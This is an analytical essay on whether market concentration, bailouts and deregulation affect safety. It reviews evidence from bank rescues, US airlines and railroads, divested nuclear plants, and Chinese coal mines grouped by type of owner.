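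Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura examined American banks that applied for government capital during the 2008 financial crisis. The government chose which applicants to help, so Duchin and Sosyura used banks' geography-based political connections to separate the effect of the aid from the effect of that selection. Banks that received aid made riskier loans and bought riskier securities afterwards. They did so mostly within the broad categories that regulators used to calculate how much capital a bank needed, so their official capital ratios improved and they looked safer by that measure, while their risk of default rose.

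Allen Berger, Raluca Roman and John Sedunov reached a more favourable conclusion about the same programme. They found that the aid reduced the recipients' contribution to risk in the financial system, mainly because the extra capital gave them a cushion. A rescue can therefore make a system safer in a crisis while encouraging individual banks to take more risk later. These results apply only partly to physical safety, because a bank that takes more risk may earn much more, whereas a power company that neglects a valve saves only the cost of maintaining it.

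### A rescue promised in advance

The Price-Anderson Act has limited the American nuclear industry's liability since 1957. It works like a rescue whose terms are known before the accident. In 1987, according to Dubin and Rothwell, private insurance covered the first $160 million of damage outside the plant. Beyond that, the owner of each of the country's roughly 100 reactors would pay up to $5 million, providing another $500 million. Above $660 million, the owner, the builders and the suppliers owed nothing more, and a court would divide the available money among the victims in proportion to their losses. Congress has since raised the limits, and by 2024 the total was about $16 billion.

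In 1987 the company whose reactor had the accident paid no more into the second fund than any other owner. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that a profit-seeking utility would wait 3.81 years to install a safety system that cut the yearly probability of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 per cent, because the system would become cheaper. Raising the maximum payment from 5 million to 105 million dollars would shorten the wait only to 3.43 years. If installing the system also earned the utility a 30 per cent discount on that payment, the wait would fall to about half a year.

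The discount has such a large effect because the utility would benefit from it after an accident at any of the 100 reactors. On these assumptions, the chance of such an accident is about 3 per cent a year, while the safety system reduces the risk of an accident at the utility's own plant by only three in 100,000. The exact waiting times depend on assumed costs and interest rates, but they suggest that the way an industry divides a loss can affect how careful its members are more than the level of the legal limit does.

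If a single company owned all 100 reactors, the 1987 rules would require it to pay the whole 500 million after an accident, far more than one of many owners would pay. But the government might not collect the money from the country's only nuclear operator.

The cap did not cover damage to the plant itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to Dubin and Rothwell, state regulators stopped the utility from earning a return on the plant. From May 1980 they let it charge customers for replacement electricity, but not for the interest on the money it borrowed to buy that electricity. Customers did not have to contribute to the clean-up, which was expected to cost a billion dollars, until after the undamaged reactor restarted in 1985. The owners lost a good deal, but customers' payments reduced the loss. A regulator can rescue a monopoly this way without spending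 tax money because customers cannot switch to another supplier. A firm with rivals would lose sales if it raised its prices to pay for an accident.

### Protecting the firm and protecting its managers

A government can rescue a company without protecting the people who ran it. The government rescued Continental Illinois because others depended on the bank, and it protected depositors and other creditors. But the shareholders lost almost everything, and the government replaced the top managers, so they still had reason to regret the risks they had taken.

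The distinction matters because managers decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a manager can save the company 5 million dollars by cutting maintenance, which raises the probability of an accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the company 600 million, the cut costs it 6 million on average, more than it saves. But the manager may receive a bonus of 200,000 dollars for the saving and lose a job worth 3 million if the accident happens. The manager's expected loss is only 30,000, so the manager makes the cut, even though nobody has promised the company a rescue. The head of a state enterprise that cannot go bankrupt, however, may be very careful if an accident means dismissal or prison.

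A government that cannot close its only supplier can still threaten to dismiss its managers, provided it can establish who was at fault and find competent replacements. The lack of rival firms makes dismissal a harsher penalty, because managers have no other firm in the industry to join, but it also means that few experienced outsiders are available to take over.

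## Airline deregulation and railroad mergers: accident rates before and after

Theory does not settle whether competition makes firms neglect safety. U.S. airlines and railroads provide some of the best evidence, because they report many minor accidents as well as disasters, and because the government changed the rules of competition for airlines in 1978 and for railroads in 1980.

### What the Airline Deregulation Act changed

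For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these powers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The Act did not change safety regulation, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to license airlines and pilots, certify aircraft and inspect maintenance. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, counted 148 airlines flying large jets in 1985, up from 60 in 1978. A wave of mergers followed. Comparing accident rates before and after the Act is therefore a more direct test of free pricing and entry than of concentration.

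Before 1978 airlines could not undercut each other's fares, so they competed on service, and some may have maintained their aircraft better than the FAA required. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991), published in the magazine of a think tank that favours deregulation, sets out the argument against it, that airlines under pressure to lower fares might give up their extra margin of safety, keep old aircraft in service and fly with less experienced pilots.

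According to Moses and Savage, the Flight Safety Foundation, which had no stake in how fares were set, reported that pilots had considerably less experience on average after deregulation, particularly at commuter and smaller jet airlines. In a survey by the pilots' union, members reported more postponed repairs and, at some airlines, pressure to accept aircraft with systems out of order.

Government oversight also weakened. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, while the agency also had to certify the new airlines. The FAA admitted that it had mostly left routine inspections undone. Moses and Savage blamed the government rather than competition, but the two are connected, because an industry that is easy to enter needs more inspectors.

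### Accident rates after 1978

Airline accident rates fell after the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Moses and Savage found that large airlines had 36 per cent fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Rose compared the ten years before the Act with the ten years after it and found that the rate fell by 54 per cent.

Neither figure shows that deregulation made flying safer, because accident rates had been falling since the 1950s as jets replaced propeller aircraft and equipment improved. The steady improvement could also hide a harmful effect. Rose therefore fitted a trend to the accident rates of 1955–1977 and extended it to 1990. The actual rates stayed close to this trend, and a regression showed no significant break in 1978. The rates for 1987–1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to distinguish a real change from chance.

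Comparing accident rates after deregulation with the earlier trend partly addresses the objection that technology was improving safety anyway. If competition had seriously damaged safety, the improvement should have slowed, and it did not visibly slow. But the trend is only a guess at what would have happened without the Act. Deregulation applied to the whole domestic industry, so there was no unaffected group of American airlines for a difference-in-differences comparison. Accident rates also vary so much from year to year that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

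Accident causes provide a more direct test of whether airlines skimped on maintenance, because skimping should have raised the share of accidents caused by equipment failure. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn classified accidents by the event that started each one. According to Rose, they found that accidents per departure at the established airlines fell by 54 per cent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while those that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent.

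Kennet's study of engine maintenance had similar results. He examined the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation the engines ran longer between visits to the maintenance shop, but they were no more likely to shut down. The airlines had apparently been doing some maintenance that added little to safety. But 42 engines are too few to rule out a small increase in risk.

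Reports of near misses between aircraft rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987, and critics of deregulation cited them as proof of danger. By 1990 the number had fallen to 456. McKenzie points out that the count depends on pilots' willingness to report. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA gave those who reported near misses immunity from penalties. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell from 1,350 to 231 in one year.

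Airline deregulation exposed some passengers to more risk. Large airlines abandoned routes to small towns, and commuter airlines with smaller aircraft took over. In 1979–85 commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on large jet airlines. The twenty largest commuter airlines, which took over most of these routes, had a rate of 0.67, and their flights made fewer stops than the jets had. Allowing for this, Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 deaths per million trips by commuter airline and 0.60 by jet. Driving the same routes would have caused about two deaths per million trips. The FAA also tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978, and their death rate fell by more than half. Because the new rules coincided with deregulation, the effects of the two on safety are difficult to separate.

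Lower fares also drew people off the roads, where the risk of death is much higher. McKenzie and John Warner estimated that this saved almost 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought it implausible that former drivers accounted for so much of the growth in flying, and McKenzie's more cautious calculation gives about 27 lives a year. A monopoly that raised fares would lead more people to drive, and its own accident record would not include the resulting road deaths.

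### New airlines

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins argued that flying would have become even safer without the new airlines. They calculated, Rose reports, that a passenger's risk of death per domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the second period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on airlines that had existed before the Act and 1 in 870,000 on 19 newcomers. By these figures, the newcomers made about 5 per cent of the flights and accounted for about 40 per cent of the risk.

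The finding rests on three fatal accidents, one each at three of the 19 newcomers. McKenzie also objects to the assumption that deregulation did nothing to make the older airlines safer. If competition led them to buy better aircraft, for example, deregulation would deserve credit for some of their improvement.

When researchers counted all accidents, not only fatal ones, new airlines looked no worse than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference between 25 new airlines and established ones, and the new airlines seemed to spend a larger share of their resources on maintenance. Evans studied 105 airlines and estimated that new ones had less than half the accident rate of comparable established ones, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. The result for fatal accidents also depends on which airlines count as new. Most studies count World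 Airways, which had two accidents in very few flights, as new, although it had flown charters long before 1978.

Inexperience is the most plausible explanation for any extra fatal accidents at new airlines. Per departure, new airlines had almost four times as many accidents that began with pilot error as the large established airlines did. Rose also found that, across the industry, airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents. If inexperience is the reason, keeping newcomers out of a market would prevent some accidents even if competition between experienced firms did not reduce safety.

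### Profits and accidents

A second group of studies tests whether airlines with less money have more accidents. The economist Devra Golbe compared eleven large airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70 and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Rose notes that samples this small may miss a real effect.

Her own study, described earlier, compared each airline's profits with its accidents in the following year, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the losses. An operating margin five percentage points higher, such as 10 per cent of revenue instead of 5, was associated with over 15 per cent fewer fatal accidents, a larger difference than for accidents of all kinds. Evans found a similar relationship for total accidents among nearly 100 airlines.

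The link between profits and safety held mainly for smaller airlines and was clearest for incidents, which are mishaps less serious than accidents. The same rise in profit margin was associated with about 20 per cent fewer incidents at the smallest airlines in Rose's sample and 10 to 12 per cent fewer at the medium-sized ones. At the very largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year and that the FAA watches them more closely. A merger may therefore raise profits without making the merged airline safer, because it creates a large airline, where profits seem to matter least for safety.

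Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, examined cost pressure on the whole industry using monthly counts of the 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at large American airlines from 1990 to 2014. When the price of jet fuel rose by 10 per cent, the count was 8 to 9 per cent higher three months later. This result was not significant at the other delays he tried. Inspectors also found more violations of workplace safety rules after fuel prices or interest rates rose, which suggests that managers were cutting back.

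### Direct tests of concentration

Few studies measure airline concentration itself. Stamolampros included the monthly HHI of the domestic market in the same analysis. When the index rose by 1 per cent from one month to the next, there were about 2.9 per cent fewer accidents and incidents. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.8 per cent fewer to 0.1 per cent more. The design is also poorly suited to the question because it relates the change in concentration during a month to accidents in the same month, whereas a merger would presumably affect training and maintenance over years.

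Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, studied the number of people injured on board in 850 accidents and incidents at large American airlines from 1995 to 2018. After controlling for the captain's experience, the aircraft's weight and age, flying conditions, the airline and the year, he found that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition, equivalent to a 147-point fall in the HHI, was associated with more than five times as many expected injuries.

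That estimate is too large to believe. A merger between airlines with 10 and 7 per cent of passengers would raise the index by 140 points, which the estimate implies would prevent about four fifths of the injuries. The confidence interval is also very wide, from about 1.2 to about 26 times as many injuries. Only 19 of the 850 events destroyed the aircraft, but these killed an average of 94 per cent of those on board, so the result probably depends on a few crashes. Sleiman even writes that injuries rise with the market share of the largest airlines, the opposite of his conclusion, apparently because he had inverted that measure.

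One study links concentration to fewer mishaps and the other to less severe ones. But both studies are weak, and neither covers a concentrated national market. In Sleiman's data the HHI ranged from about 720 to 1,250, well below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. The results therefore compare a competitive market with a slightly less competitive one and cannot show what would happen with only one or two airlines.

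### The American record since 2009

In February 2009 a Colgan Air commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board. For almost sixteen years afterwards no American passenger airline had a crash with heavy loss of life, although accidents in 2018 and 2019 killed one passenger each. Many airlines merged during these years and the decade before. Sleiman credits the safe years partly to the mergers, but also to better equipment and to cooperation among regulators, airlines and unions, which shared safety data.

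On 29 January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. On 4 November a UPS cargo aircraft crashed on take-off from Louisville, killing its crew of three and at least eleven people on the ground. The same four passenger airlines dominated the market in 2025 and during the long period without a disaster before it, so concentration alone cannot explain that period or why it ended.

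### Railroad mergers

Railroads allow a better test because their market became much more concentrated and they have thousands of accidents a year. Shashoua and colleagues analyzed nearly 200,000 accidents from 1975 to 2016, about two thirds of them derailments. The data include accidents in which damage to track and equipment exceeded a threshold, which was $10,500 in 2014.

Researchers related the number of railroad accidents in each state and quarter to the state's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, scaled here from 0 to 100. In the simplest model, each additional point went with 0.30 fewer accidents. That figure shrank to 0.055 after they controlled for train mileage, the local economy, permanent differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, the seasons and changes within each region. At 2016 levels, the smaller figure means that a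 1 per cent rise in concentration went with about 0.4 per cent fewer accidents.

These controls largely account for improvements in technology and safety rules that were happening anyway. A new federal law or a better braking system that helped every state equally would not affect the estimate, and neither would an improvement confined to one region. But by this estimate, concentration accounted for little of the improvement. A 20-point rise in concentration in every state (2,000 on the usual scale) would prevent about one accident per state per quarter, or a little over 200 a year nationwide. By comparison, the annual total fell by almost 8,000 between 1980 and 2015.

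| Year | Large railroads | Accidents | Accidents per million train-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 41 | 10,234 | 14.9 |
| 1990 | 18 | 3,551 | 6.2 |
| 2000 | 9 | 3,591 | 5.2 |
| 2010 | 9 | 2,449 | 3.7 |
| 2015 | 8 | 2,407 | 3.5 |

The first two columns of figures come from Shashoua and colleagues, and the rates are calculated from the mileage they report. Railroads merged and accidents fell steeply in the 1980s, but the Staggers Act had also just deregulated the industry. The accident rate fell by about 16 per cent in the 1990s, when the number of large railroads halved, and by almost 30 per cent in the next decade, when the number stayed the same.

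Even the small estimated effect may be overstated. In the late 1970s the less concentrated half of the observations averaged 81 accidents per quarter, and the more concentrated half averaged 20. By 2015–16 the averages were 12 and 5. Both halves improved by roughly 80 per cent, but the number of accidents fell much more in the less concentrated half, and the model measures changes in numbers, not percentages. If the states with many railroads also saw the most mergers, the estimated effect of mergers would include some of the decline that would have happened anyway. When Shashoua and colleagues used only data from 1990 onwards, after the steepest fall, the estimate dropped by 60 per cent but remained statistically significant.

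There are three proposed ways in which railroad consolidation could prevent accidents. Railroads with higher revenue can invest more in track and equipment. Larger companies need fewer hours of labour and can concentrate on their main business. Finally, trains spend less time exchanging freight cars with other companies, a dangerous job that killed six workers between 2009 and 2013. The first explanation fits older research. Golbe found that profitable railroads had fewer accidents than unprofitable ones before deregulation, and Savage found that declining finances in the 1960s increased accidents. The third doesn't depend on protection from competition, since two railroads that remained rivals could get some of the same benefit by exchanging fewer cars.

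To test these explanations, the study measured how much of the link between concentration and accidents disappeared when it controlled for each factor. Investment accounted for 67 per cent of the link, labour hours for 78 per cent and car exchanges for 68 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the study tested each factor separately and the three overlap. The test also left out the main model's year-by-year controls, so two things that changed steadily over the same decades could look like cause and effect.

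Shashoua and colleagues calculate that a railroad monopoly would have about 1,000 fewer accidents a year than a perfectly competitive industry. They acknowledge that the national industry has never been a monopoly and that consolidation might do harm beyond a certain point. Some states have had only one railroad, but those railroads still competed with trucks and answered to a regulator that could compare them with railroads elsewhere.

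## The sale and consolidation of US nuclear plants

Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 nuclear reactors running in the United States passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The other 55 stayed under price regulation, which gives researchers a comparison group that they lacked for airline deregulation. The NRC continued to regulate the safety of all 103. The sales also left fewer companies owning more of the reactors, so they are relevant to the effects of concentration as well as competition.

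### How the plants changed hands

For four decades, utilities owned every American power reactor, and few had more than one or two. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, explain why cost-based prices gave a utility little reason to keep a reactor running. When the reactor stood idle, the utility used more expensive power stations instead, and the regulator let it charge customers for the difference. Regulators could refuse these charges but rarely did, because they couldn't easily tell bad luck from bad management and did not want to seem to punish a plant for being cautious.

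In the late 1990s some states opened electricity generation to competition and pressed utilities to give up their power stations. Some utilities sold their reactors to other companies, and others moved them to an unregulated subsidiary of the same parent. Both kinds of transfer took the plant out of price regulation, which is called divestiture. High electricity prices and state politics drove the reform, not the safety records of particular reactors. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors were divested or none were.

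The buyers built up fleets. In the mid-1990s the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors, and by 2009 it ran more than six others. Entergy, Exelon and NextEra together then had about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The industry had consolidated but was still far from a monopoly, because with those shares its HHI could not have been much above 1,100.

### Output after the sales

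Davis and Wolfram used monthly output figures for all 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009. Using a difference-in-differences method, they estimated that output at the divested reactors was higher by about 10 per cent of capacity than it would otherwise have been, a gain worth some $2.5 billion a year. Most of the gain came from fewer and shorter shutdowns, especially for refuelling.

The new owners also seem to have cut staff. At the six divested plants for which Davis and Wolfram had figures, average employment fell by 18 per cent between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5 per cent at 24 plants that utilities kept.

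Part of the gain in output may have been recovery from a bad period. Ten reactors were shut for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of them later changed hands. When Davis and Wolfram allowed for these long shutdowns in various ways, the estimated gain shrank somewhat but remained large.

### Five measures of safety

Critics of the sales had feared that plants would produce more with fewer staff. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the *New York Times* in 2000 that a buyer might be committed to nuclear power or might only want to make a quick profit. In a preliminary assessment of the industry's consolidation, the NRC noted that efficient plants also tended to be the safest, but warned that excessive cost-cutting could do harm in the longer term. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of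 US airlines, US railroads and British nuclear power that found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation.

The most thorough test is in Hausman's 2013 dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, whose nuclear chapter became *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). It uses five measures. The first three are initiating events (unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power), fires that operators reported to the NRC, and escalated enforcement (the NRC's formal notices, fines and orders for the more serious violations). The other two are the total radiation dose that a plant's workers receive in a year and the average dose per worker. Hausman chose measures that would be hard for an operator to hide. For instance, the grid's meters record a sudden loss of power.

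Before the sales, the reactors that would later be divested had records similar to those of the other reactors. From 1996 to 1998, they had 0.92 initiating events a year, compared with 1.05 for the others, and none of the five measures differed significantly between the two groups. Hausman, too, used difference-in-differences, with the reactors that stayed under price regulation as the comparison group.

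| | Average per reactor per year | Change after divestiture | 95% range | Change for a given output | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 0.86 | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% | −44% to −9% |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% | −80% to +10% |
| Escalated enforcement | 0.44 | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% | −67% to −1% |

The ranges follow from the standard errors that Hausman reports. All three counts fell, but none of the falls in the third column is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Fires are so rare that 34 reactors had none in the whole period and contribute nothing to the estimate. Total worker exposure fell by 25 per cent and average exposure by 18 per cent, but both estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an increase. The measures also overlap, since a fire can cause a shutdown and a shutdown can lead to a fine, so the five falls are weaker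 evidence than five independent findings would be. The data are fairly good evidence that divestiture did not cause a large deterioration. An increase of more than about 6 per cent in initiating events or enforcement actions is unlikely.

The last two columns adjust for running time, because a reactor that runs for more of the year has more time in which something can go wrong. If running time rises by 10 per cent while initiating events fall by 17 per cent, events per hour of operation fall by about a quarter, close to Hausman's direct estimate of 28 per cent. The adjusted results are larger, and two of the three are significant at the 5 per cent level. They are the better guide to how carefully the new owners ran their plants. For people living near a reactor, however, the weaker results in the third column are the relevant ones, because their risk depends on the number of accidents per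 year.

### The cost of an idle reactor

Hausman's explanation is that a competitive owner loses money whenever its reactor stops. At the prices Davis and Wolfram use, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for about 60 dollars and spends 7 dollars on fuel per megawatt-hour, so it loses almost 1.3 million dollars for each day it is shut. Suppose a repair costs 500,000 dollars and cuts the risk of a ten-day shutdown by five percentage points. The repair would save the owner about 640,000 dollars on average, so a competitive owner makes the repair. A utility that can charge customers for the repair and the replacement electricity earns the same whether or not it does the work.

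The same incentive can work against safety. A repair that itself required a one-day shutdown would cost the competitive owner almost 1.8 million dollars, and the owner would put it off. Hausman therefore does not claim that theory predicts the result, which depends on how much maintenance a plant can do while running, what the state regulator lets a utility charge for, and whether the equipment that keeps the plant running also keeps it safe.

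Some hazards, such as poor storage of spent fuel or weak site security, may go on for years without interrupting production. The owner also doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster, because the Price-Anderson Act limits its liability. For hazards like these, the owner loses sales only if the NRC finds the problem and orders the plant to close. Hausman writes that the mechanism "relies heavily on a strong safety regulator" and that the result might not hold if regulation became less strict.

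### Fleet size

A company with many reactors can employ its own refuelling specialists, move them from plant to plant and spread good practice. After its merger, the Ohio company FirstEnergy held a conference call every morning in which staff from its plants discussed possible problems. Davis and Wolfram estimated that each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with an extra 0.48 percentage points of output. The average operator gained three or four reactors, which would account for less than two of the ten points. The estimate was not statistically significant in their main analysis, but it was significant among reactors that utilities never gave up.

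Hausman generally found no effect on safety from the number of reactors that a plant's parent company owned. In the railroad results, by contrast, concentration was associated with slightly fewer accidents. Hausman also tested whether buying divested plants changed a company's safety record at the plants it still ran under price regulation. Of the safety measures, only enforcement actions fell at those plants, perhaps because a company with many plants fears that a violation at one will bring inspectors to the others.

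Fleet size may have mattered so little partly because the industry already shared what it learned. After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor operators realised that an accident at any one plant could close all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on good practice. Through the institute, a utility with a single reactor can learn from the whole industry without merging. If utilities that kept their plants copied the new owners' methods this way, they would have become safer too, and Hausman's estimates would understate the benefit of the sales.

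### Millstone

The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows that a price-regulated utility could also cut costs at the expense of safety. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, had three reactors there. In March 1996 a *Time* magazine cover story told of George Galatis, an engineer who had objected to the way the plant unloaded its spent fuel. NRC inspectors found many other problems, and by that spring all three reactors were shut and could not restart without the NRC's approval. One returned to service in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. The NRC fined the company 2.1 million dollars, and in 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges, including giving false information to the NRC.

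Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal's 2005 book, *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, attributes the problems at Millstone to the company's strategy of cutting spending on the plant to survive the competition it expected. Price regulation didn't prevent the neglect, and if they are right, the prospect of competition helped to cause it.

Northeast Utilities sold Millstone to Dominion in 2001, so the plant's worst years fall before divestiture in the data. Hausman's results hold when she leaves out any single plant, but enforcement actions had been rising at the divested plants before they were sold. Some of the 35 per cent fall in enforcement may therefore have happened without a sale, because unusually bad periods tend to be followed by improvement.

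### A replication

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the method and data. The effect of divestiture became much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer significant in any version of the analysis. Hausman (2019) responded in the same journal, in *Comment*.

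Because most of the sales took place between 1999 and 2002, an effect that depends on those two years and appears only in 2008 might be a coincidence. But new owners may need years to retrain staff and replace equipment, and Hausman found that the divested plants improved gradually relative to the others. Two years of data are too few to tell which explanation is right. The replication weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but it doesn't suggest that they made reactors more dangerous. It also doesn't affect the results for fires and enforcement.

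### Reactors in other countries

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019), a preliminary paper, extended the study of output to almost all the world's power reactors, measuring the share of potential output that each was available to produce. Electricity reform was associated with large gains in availability in the United States and Canada and with modest gains or none elsewhere. Countries did not choose their reforms at random, and Benson's first attempts to correct for this suggested smaller effects, possibly none, though he had little confidence in those calculations.

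In a 1993 study, Richard Lester and Mark McCabe found that French reactors were more reliable than American ones. They attributed this to France's standard designs and its single national operator. But from 2009 to 2018, according to Benson, American reactors were available to produce about 91 per cent of their potential output and French ones about 75 per cent. The figure was also about 75 per cent in Britain, which had privatised most of its reactors, and it was 89 per cent for China's state-owned reactors.

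These figures measure reliability and are a poor guide for comparing safety between countries. A fleet that shuts down for a month to inspect suspect pipes loses availability but may become safer. Within the United States, Hausman could check output against fires and violations, but this isn't possible with Benson's data.

### What the comparison cannot separate

A divested plant usually began selling at market prices, got a new owner and new managers, and joined a larger fleet, all within a few years. Hausman acknowledges that she cannot separate the effect of the new pricing rules from the effect of the new owners. Buyers also chose which plants to bid for, and a utility may have repaired a plant to make it easier to sell.

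Two other cases suggest that a monopoly that loses income when its plant stops may have much the same incentive to keep it running as a competitive firm. The Diablo Canyon plant in California stayed with a regulated monopoly, Pacific Gas and Electric, but from 1988 the company received a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced. Davis and Wolfram report that the plant's output rose substantially. In Ontario, the province kept ownership of the eight Bruce reactors and in 2001 leased them to a private partnership that also receives a contracted price for its output. Neither operator had to win customers from a rival. But these cases concern output, and nobody has shown that safety improved in the same way.

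None of the five measures captures the risk of a meltdown directly. In March 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years without causing a shutdown, so a count of unplanned shutdowns would not have revealed it. NRC staff had prepared an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency agreed to let it run until February 2002.

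### Owners and the regulator today

Ownership of the fleet has changed again since 2009, when Hausman's data end. Exelon spun off its power stations as a new company, Constellation, in 2022, and Entergy has sold or closed the reactors it bought outside its home region. Duke Energy and Southern Company own the largest price-regulated fleets, and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs seven reactors. In January 2025 Constellation, which owns the largest nuclear fleet, agreed to buy Calpine, the largest owner of gas plants, for $29.1 billion. Energy Central's *Does Constellation + Calpine = monopoly power?* reports an analysis from the University of California, Berkeley, which concluded that the combined company could raise prices in several major markets. This need not weaken the company's reasons to keep reactors running because, as Hausman notes, a company that wanted to restrict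 supply would idle its more expensive gas plants first.

Cheap gas can weaken this incentive by making plants unprofitable. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has few future sales to protect, and Hausman warned that it might skip repairs. In the 2010s, several divested plants closed early, including Entergy's Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The NRC moved Pilgrim to the lowest safety category in which a reactor may still operate in September 2015, and a month later Entergy announced that it would close the plant by 2019. Because the rating came first, it doesn't show that the decision to close caused the neglect, but Pilgrim was already losing money.

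In such cases safety depends mostly on the regulator. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. This is only a correlation, and the states that intervened in licensing may also have watched their plants more closely afterwards, but it fits the view that scrutiny improves safety.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider the scientific model behind its radiation limits, and revise its inspection programme for existing reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens, with final rules due by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Faster licensing of new reactors need not make old ones less safe, and some of the agency's requirements may well have been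 wasteful. But the owners in Hausman's study knew that the NRC had kept Millstone shut for more than two years, and an owner who doubted that it would do so again would have less reason to make repairs promptly.

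## Deaths in China's coal mines by type of owner

In China's coal industry, large state mines had far fewer deaths per tonne of coal than small, mostly private ones. Miners died so often that chance explains little of the difference. The comparison is the strongest statistical evidence that big state enterprises can be safer than many small competitors.

### Three classes of mine

In the 1990s and 2000s, Chinese statistics sorted coal mines into three classes. Large state mines, officially called "key" state mines, belonged to the central government's coal ministry until 1998 and often employed thousands of people. Local state mines belonged to provinces, prefectures and counties. Township and village mines were collectively owned in name, but private contractors ran many of them, often with a few dozen workers and poor ventilation. The table gives rounded official death rates per million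 tonnes of coal.

| | Mid-1990s | 2005 | Share of output, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state mines | 1.2 | 1.0 | almost half |
| Local state mines | 4 | 2 | about one seventh |
| Township and village mines | 8 | 5.5 | almost two fifths |
| All mines | 5 | 2.7 | |

Village mines had nearly seven times as many deaths per tonne of coal as large state mines in the mid-1990s, and more than five times as many in 2005. If every mine had matched the death rate of the large state mines in 2005, about 2,200 miners would have died that year instead of roughly 6,000. That gap is much larger than any credible estimate from American airlines, railroads or reactors.

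Some of the gap probably came from the way the mines were run. A large state mine had engineers, a permanent workforce and access to public money for ventilation and gas drainage. A village contractor who could lose the mine at any time had little reason to buy equipment that would take ten years to pay off. Inspectors could also reach a few hundred large mines more easily than tens of thousands of small ones. A speaker at a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing said that the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state mines but virtually none in small private ones, where most fatal accidents happened.

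China's large state mines were safer than its other mines but much more dangerous than American mines, which were mostly private. The Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* gives a death rate of 0.04 for the United States in 2005, about one twenty-fifth of the rate in China's large state mines.

### Closing and merging small mines

From late 1998 the Chinese government ordered tens of thousands of small mines to close, partly for safety and partly because a glut of coal had pushed prices down and left many state mines unable to pay their workers. Many of the closed mines reopened when demand recovered, and the death toll barely changed at first. According to The Economist's *Mining safety* (2015), Wen Jiabao, soon to be prime minister, told officials in 2003 that safety was the Communist Party's priority, but more than 18,000 miners died in the next three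 years, as many as in the previous three.

Later campaigns had more effect. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting* reports that more than 9,000 small mines closed between 2006 and 2012. Starting in 2008, the government made small owners in Shanxi, the largest coal province, sell to designated large companies, many of them state-owned. Within about three years, the number of mines in the province fell from roughly 2,600 to a little over 1,000, and the number of companies that owned them fell from about 2,200 to about 130. Some of the remaining companies were private.

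The national death rate fell to 0.374 per million tonnes in 2012 and 0.24 in 2014. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* gives a rate of 0.045 for 2025, 23.7 per cent lower than the year before. That rate works out to about 220 deaths. The average in 1996–2000 was 7,619 deaths a year, according to official reports cited in Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output*.

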